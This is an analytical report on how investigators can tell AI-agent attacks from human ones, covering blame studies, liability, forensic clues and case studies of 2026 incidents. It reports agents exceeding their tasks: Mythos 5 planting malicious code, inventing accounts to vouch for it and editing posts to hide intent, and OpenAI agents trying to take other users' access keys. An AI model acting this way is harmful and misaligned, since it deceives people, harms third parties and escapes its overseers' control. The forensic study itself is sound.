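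Even a correct list of groups could not have supported the subtitle. If ten groups each carry out ten attacks, and eight of the groups each use a chatbot to polish one ransom note, then groups that use AI carried out 80% of the attacks. AI contributed to 8% of them, and an AI agent carried out none. "AI-driven" could describe any of these figures, and most readers will assume it means that AI agents carried out the attacks.

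### Cause and blame

Whether anyone told an agent to act is a question of fact. Blame also depends on what people owe each other, so an investigator can't determine it from the logs alone. Readers will assign blame anyway, and Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how they do so in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*.

British and American volunteers read a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to hacking bank accounts. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame. In one of the five studies, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

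| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

When the AI chose the method, the user's average blame fell by 37 points. When it chose the goal as well, the ratings hardly changed. These readers blamed a user who had asked for money and left the method open about as much as one whose AI system had decided on its own to pursue money and power. A report that calls an act "autonomous" without saying what the operator asked for could therefore lead readers to excuse a careless operator as well as a blameless one. The ratings depend heavily on whether anyone asked for the act, which was also the least certain part of the 53% example.

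In another study, an AI instructed a person instead. A person who hacked the accounts on the AI's orders was rated 84 for cause and 87 for blame, compared with 62 and 47 for an AI that followed the same orders from a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that readers think of a person as free to refuse.

The user's rating also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, readers blamed the user less, while their view of the AI hardly changed. A further study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the AI chose the method, the user's rating for cause fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. The two groups came from separate studies, so some of the gap may reflect who took part. Still, an investigator who describes an agent's components in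 detail may unintentionally shift blame away from its operator.

The stories presented every fact as certain. Nobody yet knows how readers assign blame when they learn there is only a 65% chance that no one gave the order.

### Liability for an agent's acts

Lawyers have begun to propose rules for dividing responsibility among the people around an agent. In tort law, under which people who suffer harm can claim compensation, Yao wants courts to use the agent's log to classify each harmful step separately. Courts would ask whether a person had set an overall objective, whether a chain of smaller goals and actions connects that objective to the harmful step, whether the step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something risky, such as spending money or publishing a claim, without asking for confirmation.

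In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client specifies the result and generally isn't liable for how the contractor achieves it.

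If no chain connects the agent's objective to the harmful step, Yao compares the agent to an employee who abandons the job to pursue private ends, in which case the employer isn't liable for the harm. Whether or not there is such a chain, Yao would put much of the liability on whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits.

These comparisons have a weakness, because a victim can sue a contractor or an employee but can't sue an AI agent. Someone else has to be sued instead, and Yao's choice of the developer works best when a company sells a finished product. An operator who assembles an agent from free software and a rented model is also the person who left it without limits. In the maintainer's case, Yao makes the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. Under California's AB 316, a defendant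 that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on its autonomy as a complete defence.

Under the law of war, using a more autonomous system can protect its operator from attack. Civilians may not be attacked unless they take a direct part in the fighting. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a civilian's act counts as direct participation only if it causes harm in "one causal step" or forms an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation. Saito and colleagues argue that a volunteer hacker who approves each of an agent's steps meets this test. A hacker who names a military target, launches an autonomous system and leaves it to run does not, because the system later makes the decisions that cause the harm and no other person takes part. The guidance would then treat this hacker like someone who works in a weapons factory. Saito and colleagues consider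 this a misclassification because the hacker chose the target and wanted the damage.

For states, autonomy makes less difference. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) applies a framework that grades three questions separately: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Answering one doesn't settle the others. For example, the paper rates the technical evidence on Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as strong, but no public record shows who authorised its release.

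A state answers for the acts of its own armed forces, whether a soldier or a machine carries them out. A commander's personal guilt is harder to establish, because it depends on what the commander knew. Malik and colleagues cite a war crimes judgment that found knowledge of a general risk insufficient. An AI agent may also act so fast that the damage is done before any warning reaches the commander. The International Criminal Court's statute also covers commanders who should have known.

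Their examples, however, are a poor test of how the framework handles AI. Stuxnet and NotPetya, the destructive worm of 2017, followed rules that their developers had written in advance. In their account, a third operation, the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon, used AI to move through American networks, but the American government's advisory describes intruders who typed commands by hand and used the victims' own administrative tools. The framework can grade whose system it was, who deployed it and who gave the order, but an investigator must separately establish that the system was an AI agent.

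## Evidence that separates an AI agent from a human

Suppose a stranger's account has submitted malicious code to a software project. The code may have come from an AI agent, a person who had a chatbot write it, or a plain script. A clue helps distinguish these cases only if it is more probable in one of them than in the others. The person with the chatbot is the hardest to distinguish from an agent, because people who use AI tools leave many of the same traces.

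| What investigators find | AI agent | Person using AI tools | Plain script |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session log in which a model chooses the steps | Usual, if anyone kept logs | Very rare | Very rare |
| Instructions for an agent, left on a server | Sometimes | Rare | Very rare |
| Traffic to a model provider during the act | Usual | Usual | Rare |
| An account that calls itself an AI | Sometimes | Rare | Sometimes |
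| A few seconds' pause before each varied step, for many hours | Usual | Rare | Rare |
| Code or text that a model wrote | Usual | Usual | Sometimes |
| Great effort spent on a trivial goal | Sometimes | Rare | Very rare |

These entries are rough judgments because hardly anyone has measured the frequencies. In *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a security practitioner says that teams that respond to break-ins don't track whether AI was involved, since it makes no difference to stopping the attack.

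### Provider and operator logs

Session logs are the best evidence for distinguishing an AI agent from a person using a chatbot or a plain script. A company that serves a model can record each session's instructions, model output, commands, and account, and an operator can keep much the same record. If an agent acted, the log shows the model generating each step in response to earlier results. If a person used a chatbot, the person's messages appear between the model's outputs. A plain script leaves no session log, except for the session in which a model wrote it, if one did.

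The fullest public example is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped the tests and reviewed all 122 runs, in which seven models had tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. They scanned the transcripts automatically and then had experts read them. In 10 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the open internet.

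AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The count depends on where one action ends and the next begins, since most of the 19 belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

To the project's maintainers, this looked like several people with accounts on GitHub, which hosted the code. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The programmer Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to post an endorsement from a second account a few minutes after its own reply, so that the two would seem unconnected. The maintainers could have suspected this, but only someone with the transcript could confirm it.

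The records leave almost no doubt that AI agents took these actions, which models they ran on, and that AISI was the operator. They are less helpful on why the agents did it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's researchers edited the agent's notes to make clear that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. An agent's answers under questioning, like a human suspect's, are therefore weak evidence of what it was doing at the time.

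Logs can also be missing, incomplete or false. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers switch logging off. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review of an attack by OpenAI's agents, estimated that its data included a bit over 90% of the agents' relevant activity. It also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had faked as experiments.

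An outsider who wants the provider's help must first identify the right session. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive string, such as a made-up reference code, in something the agent will read. The provider then searches its logs from those few minutes for the string to find the session and account. A malicious operator could have software reword everything before the model sees it, so the researchers also propose signals the agent needs to do its job, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. A match shows that the text reached a model through that account, but a person could have pasted it into a chatbot, so someone still has to read the session.

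### Recovered prompts

Investigators without logs sometimes find an agent's instructions in a file on an exposed server or in a public code repository. A prompt that gives a model a goal and a list of tools is fairly strong evidence that somebody planned to run an agent. It is weaker evidence that the agent performed a particular act, because people write prompts they never use and prompts are easy to forge. The evidence is stronger if the prompt prescribes an unusual order of steps and the victim's server recorded the same order. Coincidence is then unlikely, though a forger who had seen the server's records could have written the prompt afterwards.

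The prompt is usually the best evidence on whether anybody asked for the harm, but readers can agree on its wording and still disagree about whether the operator asked for it. AISI published the exact wording it had used. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read it and concluded that the models hadn't broken any rules but had found loopholes, and had "behaved like a genie". AISI calls the actions unsanctioned and says it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it also says it never told the agent to avoid tricking people or to stay off the open internet. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules.

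A recovered prompt may also contain only some of the instructions an agent followed. One of AISI's agents left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions, which would not appear in the prompts AISI gave them.

### Accounts and network traffic

Investigators usually link acts through the account that performed them. In AISI's incident, one agent ran several accounts and several agents used the same account. A shared account is therefore poor evidence that a single agent did everything, though it's still good evidence of a common operator unless someone stole the password.

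Network records can show that a computer was contacting a model provider while the act was under way. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that watching for this traffic was "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". It works well for distinguishing an agent from a plain script, which doesn't need to contact a model, but does little to distinguish an agent from a person with a coding assistant, because both send requests all day. An agent whose model runs on the operator's own hardware sends no requests to a provider.

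The timing of requests to a model provider may help more than their presence, because an agent normally consults its model before each step. If the victim's server recorded 40 commands and the network logs show a request to the provider a few seconds before each one, a person would have had to ask a chatbot before every command to produce the same pattern. Some beginners do work that way, but most people would run a few commands on their own.

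A software engineer in the same study was more pessimistic, and thought it "futile" to look for technical differences because an agent on someone's own computer uses the same hardware, browser and connection as its owner. That is too strong if the search includes the provider's logs, but it fairly describes what a victim can see from outside.

### Accounts that call themselves agents

Anyone can use a username or signature that identifies its owner as an AI. HUMAN Security compared the AI crawler names given in web requests with the computers that sent them. *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic*, the company's report, says that a significant portion of the requests labeled as ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. Attackers copy these names because many websites let well-known crawlers in.

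The absence of a label is equally weak evidence that the actor is human. Many agents that use websites run an ordinary browser, which identifies itself to the site exactly as a person's browser does (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026, *FP-Agent*). A few companies have begun to sign their agents' requests cryptographically. A valid signature is strong evidence of who holds the key, but signing is voluntary, and an operator with something to hide will not sign.

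Humans and agents can also both gain from having their actions attributed to the other. An agent trying to win over a suspicious maintainer does better by passing as human, as Mythos 5 evidently reasoned. A person caught doing harm may do better by blaming an agent. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, readers blamed a user far less when the AI system had chosen the method.

### Timing and pace

A script usually works faster than an agent, which has to wait for its model before each decision. The internet company Akamai found that agents' website sessions often had gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events. The pointer appeared, went straight to its target and clicked, without wandering as a person's would.

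Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying on a forum. Seven browsing agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity, each completed about 1,000 trials, and 56 students supplied 546 sessions. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish the agents from the students, and from one another, by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. Some agents pasted whole sentences at once, some repeatedly deleted and retyped their text, and some jumped to a button without crossing the space between. Browser details were much less useful because several agents used the same browser. The program detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one.

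The results are strong evidence about those seven agents on that website, but weaker evidence about how often such a program would accuse a real person. The researchers set aside a fifth of the sessions for testing, including about 109 human ones. Even if the program misjudged none of them, its true rate of false alarms could be nearly 3%, by the same rule that limits forensic surveys. On a website where one session in a hundred belongs to an agent, a 3% rate would produce about three false alarms for every agent caught. The students also came from one university, and their computer use may vary less than the public's. People who rely on password managers or screen readers might look a lot like agents.

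Akamai's false alarms were mostly people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. This is a problem for attribution because a harmful act can be just as short. An agent that sends commands straight to a server also produces no mouse movements to analyze.

Bollinger and colleagues asked three experts about behaviour, and all three doubted that timing would expose a capable agent. One recalled that hackers began adding random delays to their programs once defenders learned to look for perfect regularity. Another expected an agent to work office hours. The third thought an agent with plenty of time could spread its work out like anyone else, so it might have nothing to disguise. Mythos 5 planned to delay its second account's comment, which is a small example of an agent choosing its timing to mislead.

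### People behind agent accounts on Moltbook

Timing can also expose a person who is posing as an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026, with people supposedly only watching. Posts in which agents seemed to found religions or plot against humanity drew worldwide attention. The software behind most of these agents wakes them on a regular schedule, and Ning Li used this in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). An agent should post at fairly even intervals unless its owner keeps prompting it.

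Li measured how regularly accounts posted with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An account that posts every four hours, give or take ten minutes, scores about 0.04. One with gaps of five minutes, twenty minutes and nine hours scores above 1. Li traced none of six viral episodes to an account that clearly ran by itself. Three came from accounts with irregular timing, one from an account with a mixed pattern, and two from accounts with too few posts to judge.

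The timing of posts is good evidence against the claim that the famous posts proved anything about independent agents, but it is weaker evidence about any one account. Irregular gaps show that something other than the schedule triggered a post, possibly a reply from another agent or a setting the owner had changed. Regular gaps don't rule out a person, since an owner can tell an agent exactly what to publish the next time it runs.

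The method also needs adjusting before it is used elsewhere. Evenly timed activity points to an agent on Moltbook, where the main alternative is a person, but requests that reach a server every 60 seconds point to a script.

### Machine-written code and text

In AISI's incident, the AI agent Mythos 5 attacked a project maintained by a real person, but it often inferred that the maintainer was another AI agent planted for the exercise. It based this on a file in the project called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues classify the inference as invalid, because a person who uses the coding assistant would have the same file. In another answer, Mythos 5 cited a computer that contacted GitHub every minute or two as a sign of a maintainer agent, though a lot of ordinary software does that.

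Human investigators can easily make the same mistake with the style of code or text. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the packages that a model wrote and 2% of those a person wrote. A flag is then 45 times as probable if a model wrote the package. But suppose also that a model wrote half of the packages that people upload. The detector will flag 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 2% = 46% of people's packages. If an agent's packages are always machine-written, a flag is only about twice as probable for an agent as for a person. A perfect detector would do barely better, because it can't tell who uploaded the code.

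As more people use coding assistants, the likelihood ratio for AI-written code falls towards 1. It is also close to 1 when the alternative explanation is a plain script, since a model may well have written that too. The detector's error rates are uncertain in a real case because a short file contains little evidence, newer models may write differently from those the detector was trained on, and a person may have edited the result.

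Small habits can be more useful than a general score. A machine learning engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that agents may favour particular domain names or cloud companies, and gave the example of misplaced emojis in a system's health-check messages. Such habits might link two attacks to the same kind of agent, but they are easy to copy once somebody publishes a list, and the emoji example is a single anecdote.

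### Excessive thoroughness and other conduct

Bollinger and colleagues asked a cybersecurity practitioner, a threat-modeling researcher, and an AI safety researcher how autonomous AI would differ from a person misusing AI. The three experts put the most trust in what an attacker produces and how well it fits the goal.

One sign was over-thoroughness. The practitioner said a human attacker does the minimum and might disguise one function and rename a few variables, while an autonomous AI doesn't get tired or bored and might disguise an entire codebase. The practitioner and the safety researcher also expected a mismatch between capability and goal, with an attacker using the skills of a state agency on something trivial. The threat modeller suggested looking for missing traces of dealings on underground markets, where human criminals often buy stolen passwords or hire help, because an AI system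 could do everything itself.

They saw almost no difference between AI agents and human attackers in single steps, such as the response to a blocked connection. The safety researcher thought the first such agents might simply behave strangely. As an example, the researcher described an AI that had tried to submit invented research to an open-source repository, which no sensible attacker would do.

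Three interviews are weak evidence. Even if the experts had been a random sample, agreement among all three would be compatible with as few as 37% of experts holding the same view, because 0.37³ is about 5%. They also agreed about something none of them had observed. Bollinger and colleagues, writing in a paper published in June 2026, a month before AISI's incident, say they know of no confirmed rogue attack by a fully autonomous AI. The interviews are a reasonable source of ideas to test, but they can't supply a likelihood ratio.

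AISI's case fits these ideas fairly well. To solve a practice exercise, Mythos 5 invented people and used them to argue with a stranger, emailed malicious files, and hid instructions for other AI systems. But one case can't show how often human attackers do as much. The case also shows why the mismatch between capability and goal is hard to use as evidence. The maintainers saw somebody trying to plant malicious code in public software, a sensible goal for a criminal. Only AISI, which had set the exercise and held the logs, could see that the goal was trivial. Outsiders can see thoroughness, but well-funded human teams are thorough too.

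### Agents that imitate hacking groups

Companies that trace cyberattacks also tell human groups apart by their behaviour. They compare an intruder's techniques with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods that known groups use. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested in *Synthetic APTs* (2026) whether this still works when the intruder is an AI agent told to imitate a group. APT, short for "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's term for a skilled and patient hacking group, often one that works for a state.

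In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was given the catalogue's descriptions of five groups in turn: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. Each version attacked two simulated networks, once against each of two AI models defending them, for 20 experiments in total. The attackers broke into the company network all 10 times, but on a better-segmented military network they were stopped or nearly stopped all 10 times.

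The agent began every attack by scanning the network, listing the services running on it and trying to guess passwords, whichever group it was imitating. In 8 of the 10 company attacks, it also took over the defenders' monitoring software and used it to issue commands, a technique that none of the groups' descriptions mention. The attacks differed only later. For example, the APT28 version logged in with stolen password hashes, which are scrambled copies of passwords, and the APT41 version captured passwords as people typed them.

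In the company network, 55% to 80% of the techniques each version used appear in the catalogue's entry for the group it was imitating.

| Group imitated | Techniques used | Found in that group's entry |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that an analyst could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups, so anyone with a capable model could stage a false flag. Elsewhere they argue nearly the opposite, that the agents' behavior is too generic to bear much resemblance to that of the assigned groups. The first claim rests on the finding that most of what an agent did was in the group's entry, and the second on the finding that the agent used at most about a third of the relevant techniques listed there.

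The match rates are also less impressive than they look, because they compare each agent only with the group it was imitating. Many groups scan networks and guess passwords, so an agent posing as APT28 may match APT29's entry almost as well. To test whether the imitation would fool analysts, researchers would need to compare each attack with all five entries, or give the records to analysts who don't know which group was assigned. The agents also lacked features that analysts often rely on, such as custom malware and encrypted channels for controlling it.

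The experiment used one attacking model, with the same set of tools in all 20 runs. A smaller check with different software reproduced the distinctive techniques for two of the groups. The study still shows that resemblance to a known group, especially in the opening steps, is weaker evidence than it was when imitating a group took real expertise. It is less useful for telling an agent from a human, because people also scan networks and try default passwords, and the study had no human attackers for comparison.

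### Clues that share a cause

Investigators rarely have a single decisive clue, so they combine small ones, but clues about AI agents are often far from independent.

In the package example, half of the packages that people upload contain machine-written code. Suppose an investigator notices tidy comments, a long description and cheerful variable names in a package. Each feature appears in 80% of machine-written packages and 5% of the others, so it appears in 80% of agents' packages and 42.5% of people's, a ratio of 1.9. The table starts from a 20% chance that an agent uploaded the package.

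| Features found | Ratio if multiplied | Probability of an agent | Correct ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 63% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 10 | About 560 | 99% | 2.0 | 33% |

All ten features appear because a model wrote the package. The first one or two nearly establish that, and the rest only confirm it. Because half of people's packages are also written by a model, no number of these features can push the likelihood ratio for an AI agent over a human above 2. An investigator who multiplies the ratios for all ten features as if they were independent will be almost certain that an AI agent was responsible, though that is probably false.

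An agent used many of the 32 techniques that linked it to APT28 because it had read one description of the group, so the techniques were not independent evidence. If each were twice as probable for APT28 as for anyone else, treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios would give odds of about four billion to one that Russian military intelligence was responsible.

Deception is another shared cause. Someone who wants to blame an agent can choose the username, plant a prompt and add pauses all at once. If there is a 1-in-50 chance that a guilty person would do all this, the clues' combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 50, however many there are. The two GitHub accounts that agreed about Mythos 5's code were likewise a single source, although the first publicly thanked the second for its "independent verification".

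A practical check is whether each new clue would still surprise someone who already accepted the explanation for the previous ones. If a model wrote the code, another tidy comment isn't surprising. A record that the account contacted a model provider before every command would be surprising, because a person who had pasted in machine-written code would have no reason to do that.

Evidence is strongest when records from separate systems match. If the same forty commands appear in the same order in both the victim's logs and the model provider's, a forger would have needed access to both systems.

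## How the 2026 agent incidents were graded

Anyone could download the packages uploaded to RubyGems, but only the uploader had logs of how they were made, so investigators had an incomplete record. Between May and September, the public explanation changed from an unnamed attacker to OpenAI's agents.

### RubyGems in May

More than 2,000 packages reached the registry on 11 and 12 May. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team called this "a major malicious attack", and Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which runs the registry, called it "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign". Both phrases describe a purpose but give no confidence grade.

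On 13 May, Edwards, a researcher at the security company Socket, published an analysis of 155 of the packages and package versions and named the campaign GemStuffer. The packages contained pages copied from the websites of three London councils. Because those pages were already public, Edwards found the campaign "harder to classify" and listed, without probabilities, four things it "may be": registry spam, a trial version of a worm, an automated scraper using RubyGems for storage, or a deliberate test of how easily people can abuse a registry.

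Edwards was much less careful when identifying the author. He wrote that one detail of how the code saved files "reveals" an experienced Ruby programmer, and that the use of three access keys "is a compartmentalization strategy". A language model trained on a lot of Ruby code would be able to produce that detail too, so it does little to distinguish an experienced programmer from an AI agent. Several agents with separate accounts would also leave several keys.

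The scraper explanation was close to what the packages did. But an AI agent wasn't among the candidates, so evidence about the other four could not have led to the right answer.

### The wiki agents

Evidence from another website changed how the incidents were understood. On 4 September, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) reported in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. The agents had used it in May and June to swap answers during a timed task that involved looking things up on the web.

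Von Arx and colleagues chose a separate phrase for each claim:

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI agents wrote the posts | Stated as fact |
| The agents were OpenAI's | They "appear to be internal OpenAI agents" |
| How the episode unfolded | "Our best guess" |
| OpenAI found the message board | "We believe" |
| These were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face | "Probably" |

They also said they were unsure whether the task was part of training or testing. The phrases are undefined, so a reader can't tell whether "appear" is stronger than "believe". But using separate phrases is still more informative than giving the whole story a single grade. The page's one-line description omits these qualifications and states flatly that OpenAI "noticed and said nothing".

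The evidence that OpenAI noticed is fairly good. Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had edited it on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped on 22 June, apart from edits on two days in July. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of the agents stopping on that particular day would be roughly 1 in 30. Both events could also have a common cause, such as a test that was ending anyway.

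OpenAI then confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, which gave investigators a reference sample to compare with other strange activity.

### RubyGems in September

Kitts and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the wiki report, published their RubyGems findings a week later. The title states as fact that OpenAI agents carried out the attack, but in the text they write "We believe". In the acknowledgements, they thank Jonas Wiedermann-Möller for discovering that agents had "likely" uploaded to RubyGems, a word that means a probability of at most 80% on ODNI's scale.

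They gave three main reasons:

- **The code.** The AI-text detector Pangram rated the packages they tested as 100% AI-generated. They called the packages "clearly" machine-written, and noted that this pointed to agents without pointing to OpenAI.
- **The names.** Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one gave a contact email address beginning with "openai".
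- **The match with the wiki.** The uploaders had looked for the same kinds of files as the wiki agents, by the same methods.

Kitts and colleagues introduce the package names containing "oai" with the words "Agents self-identified as being from OpenAI", which assumes that agents chose the names and chose them honestly. Most of the packages don't have such names, and the earliest upload they attribute to an OpenAI agent came three days before the first package with "oai" in its name.

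Some packages match the wiki more closely than others. According to the passage quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), the agents that uploaded in June accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Those that uploaded in May accessed different files, mostly from British local government, that were "very similar in character". There were 83 packages in June and more than 2,000 in May, so the best evidence covers the smaller batch. Of all the packages, 1,397 mention a web service that the wiki agents had also used heavily, and hundreds do not.

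The distinction between May and June is easy to lose. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, wrote that "the agents" had accessed 49 of the same files, without specifying the June agents.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded on the day the report came out. It told the Wall Street Journal that its agents had used RubyGems as a makeshift browser to collect public data (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*). In a statement that Muncaster quotes, OpenAI said that "our agents used the RubyGems platform" to carry out "benign tasks", and that it was still investigating.

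The statement settles that AI agents were involved, that they ran on OpenAI's models and that OpenAI operated them. It doesn't give dates or the number of packages, or mention any attempt to steal from other users. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to obtain other users' access keys, at least six times by Deutscher's account. RubyGems found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, though Kitts and colleagues couldn't rule it out.

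"Benign tasks" describes what OpenAI asked for. The phrase is compatible with harmful steps along the way, and with a code comment, reproduced by Willison, in which one agent called the program a "malicious crawler". That comment is weak evidence of intent, because an agent writing code that resembles an attack may use words from the security reports it learned from.

News reports didn't use more confident wording as the evidence improved. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) used one of the more cautious phrasings four days after OpenAI told the Journal what its agents were doing.

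| Date | Writer | Words about who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Edwards | "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" |
| 11 September | Kitts and colleagues | "We believe" |
| 12 September | Willison | "looks very likely" |
| 14 September | Muncaster | "the work of OpenAI agents" |
| 15 September | Kovacs | "Researchers believe" |

### An illustrative odds calculation

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of each clue, so it can show how much each of the three reasons might add. The numbers here are invented. The two hypotheses are that OpenAI's agents made the May uploads and that someone or something else did, including a person, a script or another company's agents.

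Suppose the prior odds that OpenAI's agents were responsible are 1 to 9. Machine-written code gets a likelihood ratio of 3, which would be right if OpenAI's agents always produced it and a third of the other possible culprits did. The "oai" names get 5 because agents may label their work this way, though a few other culprits might too. The match with the wiki agents gets 50.

| Evidence so far | Ratio | Odds on OpenAI's agents | Probability |
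|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Machine-written code | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| "oai" in names | 5 | 15 to 9 | 62.5% |
| Match with the wiki agents | 50 | 750 to 9 | 98.8% |

In ODNI's terms, the attribution is "likely" before the wiki match and "almost certain" after it. Willison also found the match the most convincing of the three.

The multiplication assumes that the clues are independent, and they probably aren't. An agent doing the same kind of task as the wiki agents normally writes its own code, so machine-written code is expected once an investigator accepts the match. The names may also overlap with the match, because the wiki agents called themselves OpenAI's too. The next table shows how the result changes when the overlapping clues are given no weight, when the match is weaker, and when the prior odds are about ten times lower.

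| Clues counted | Combined ratio | Prior odds 1 to 9 | Prior odds 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 750 | 98.8% | 88% |
| Names and match | 250 | 97% | 72% |
| Match only | 50 | 85% | 34% |
| All three, but the match is worth 10 | 150 | 94% | 60% |
| Match only, worth 10 | 10 | 53% | 9% |

With prior odds of 1 to 9, OpenAI's agents remain the best explanation in every row, but "almost certain" is justified only in the first two. With prior odds of 1 to 99, almost any answer is possible. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the prior odds and the wiki match, and much less on the "oai" names.

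In May, few people had reason to think that a company's test agents were loose on public websites. If the prior odds were 1 to 999, the code and the names together would have raised the probability only to 1.5%. Edwards could have noticed both clues and still reasonably doubted that OpenAI was involved.

By September the prior odds were higher, because OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki posts. The wiki case raises the prior odds by showing that OpenAI's agents were misusing websites in those same weeks, and it also supplies the sample for the match. Using it for both is legitimate as long as the investigator sets the prior odds without considering how similar the two cases look.

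The prior odds also depend on how an investigator finds a case. According to Willison, the wiki's discoverers went looking for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack and had Kimi K3, a Chinese model, suggest the kinds of site to search. If such a search covers 1,000 strange episodes and OpenAI's agents caused ten of them, the prior odds for each episode are 1 to 99, and the right-hand column applies.

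Later discoveries raise the prior odds again. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays a Reuters report that six groups of investigators had traced the agents to more than ten further websites. But agents that announce who made them are easier to find, so OpenAI's share of known cases may well be larger than its share of all cases.

The ratio for the match is also open to doubt. If another company had given its agents the same set of questions, perhaps bought from the same supplier, those agents would have opened many of the same files. The match would then be excellent evidence against a human uploader but poor evidence about which provider was involved, and identifying the provider would depend on the "oai" names. This is speculation, but the 49 shared files can't rule it out.

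The inference from June to May also adds uncertainty. If there is a 99% chance that the June packages are OpenAI's and a 90% chance that the same operator was behind the May flood, there is about an 89% chance that OpenAI was behind the May flood.

OpenAI's statement makes most of this uncertainty irrelevant. If half of guilty companies would admit to such a thing and one innocent company in a thousand would do so by mistake, the admission has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises even the lowest figure in the table from 9% to 98%. This applies to the May uploads in general, not to every package.

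### Transluce and the scanning service

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used the same reference sample on a different set of records in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, a report for the AI research nonprofit Transluce published on 23 September. The report covers tens of thousands of requests "apparently made by autonomous AI agents" to urlquery, a service that scans web pages for security threats.

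In three episodes, someone sent a few attack attempts to a public data provider. Cable and colleagues linked two of them to the wiki agents because of "shared targets, tactics, and timing".

| Target | Dates | Linked to the wiki agents? |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No |
| Data USA | 28 May | Yes |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Yes |

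All three episodes fall within the month when the wiki agents were active, so the difference between the New Mexico episode and the other two must come from the targets and tactics, not the dates. Leaving its attribution open was right, because good evidence linking the agents to the other two episodes doesn't show that they were behind this one.

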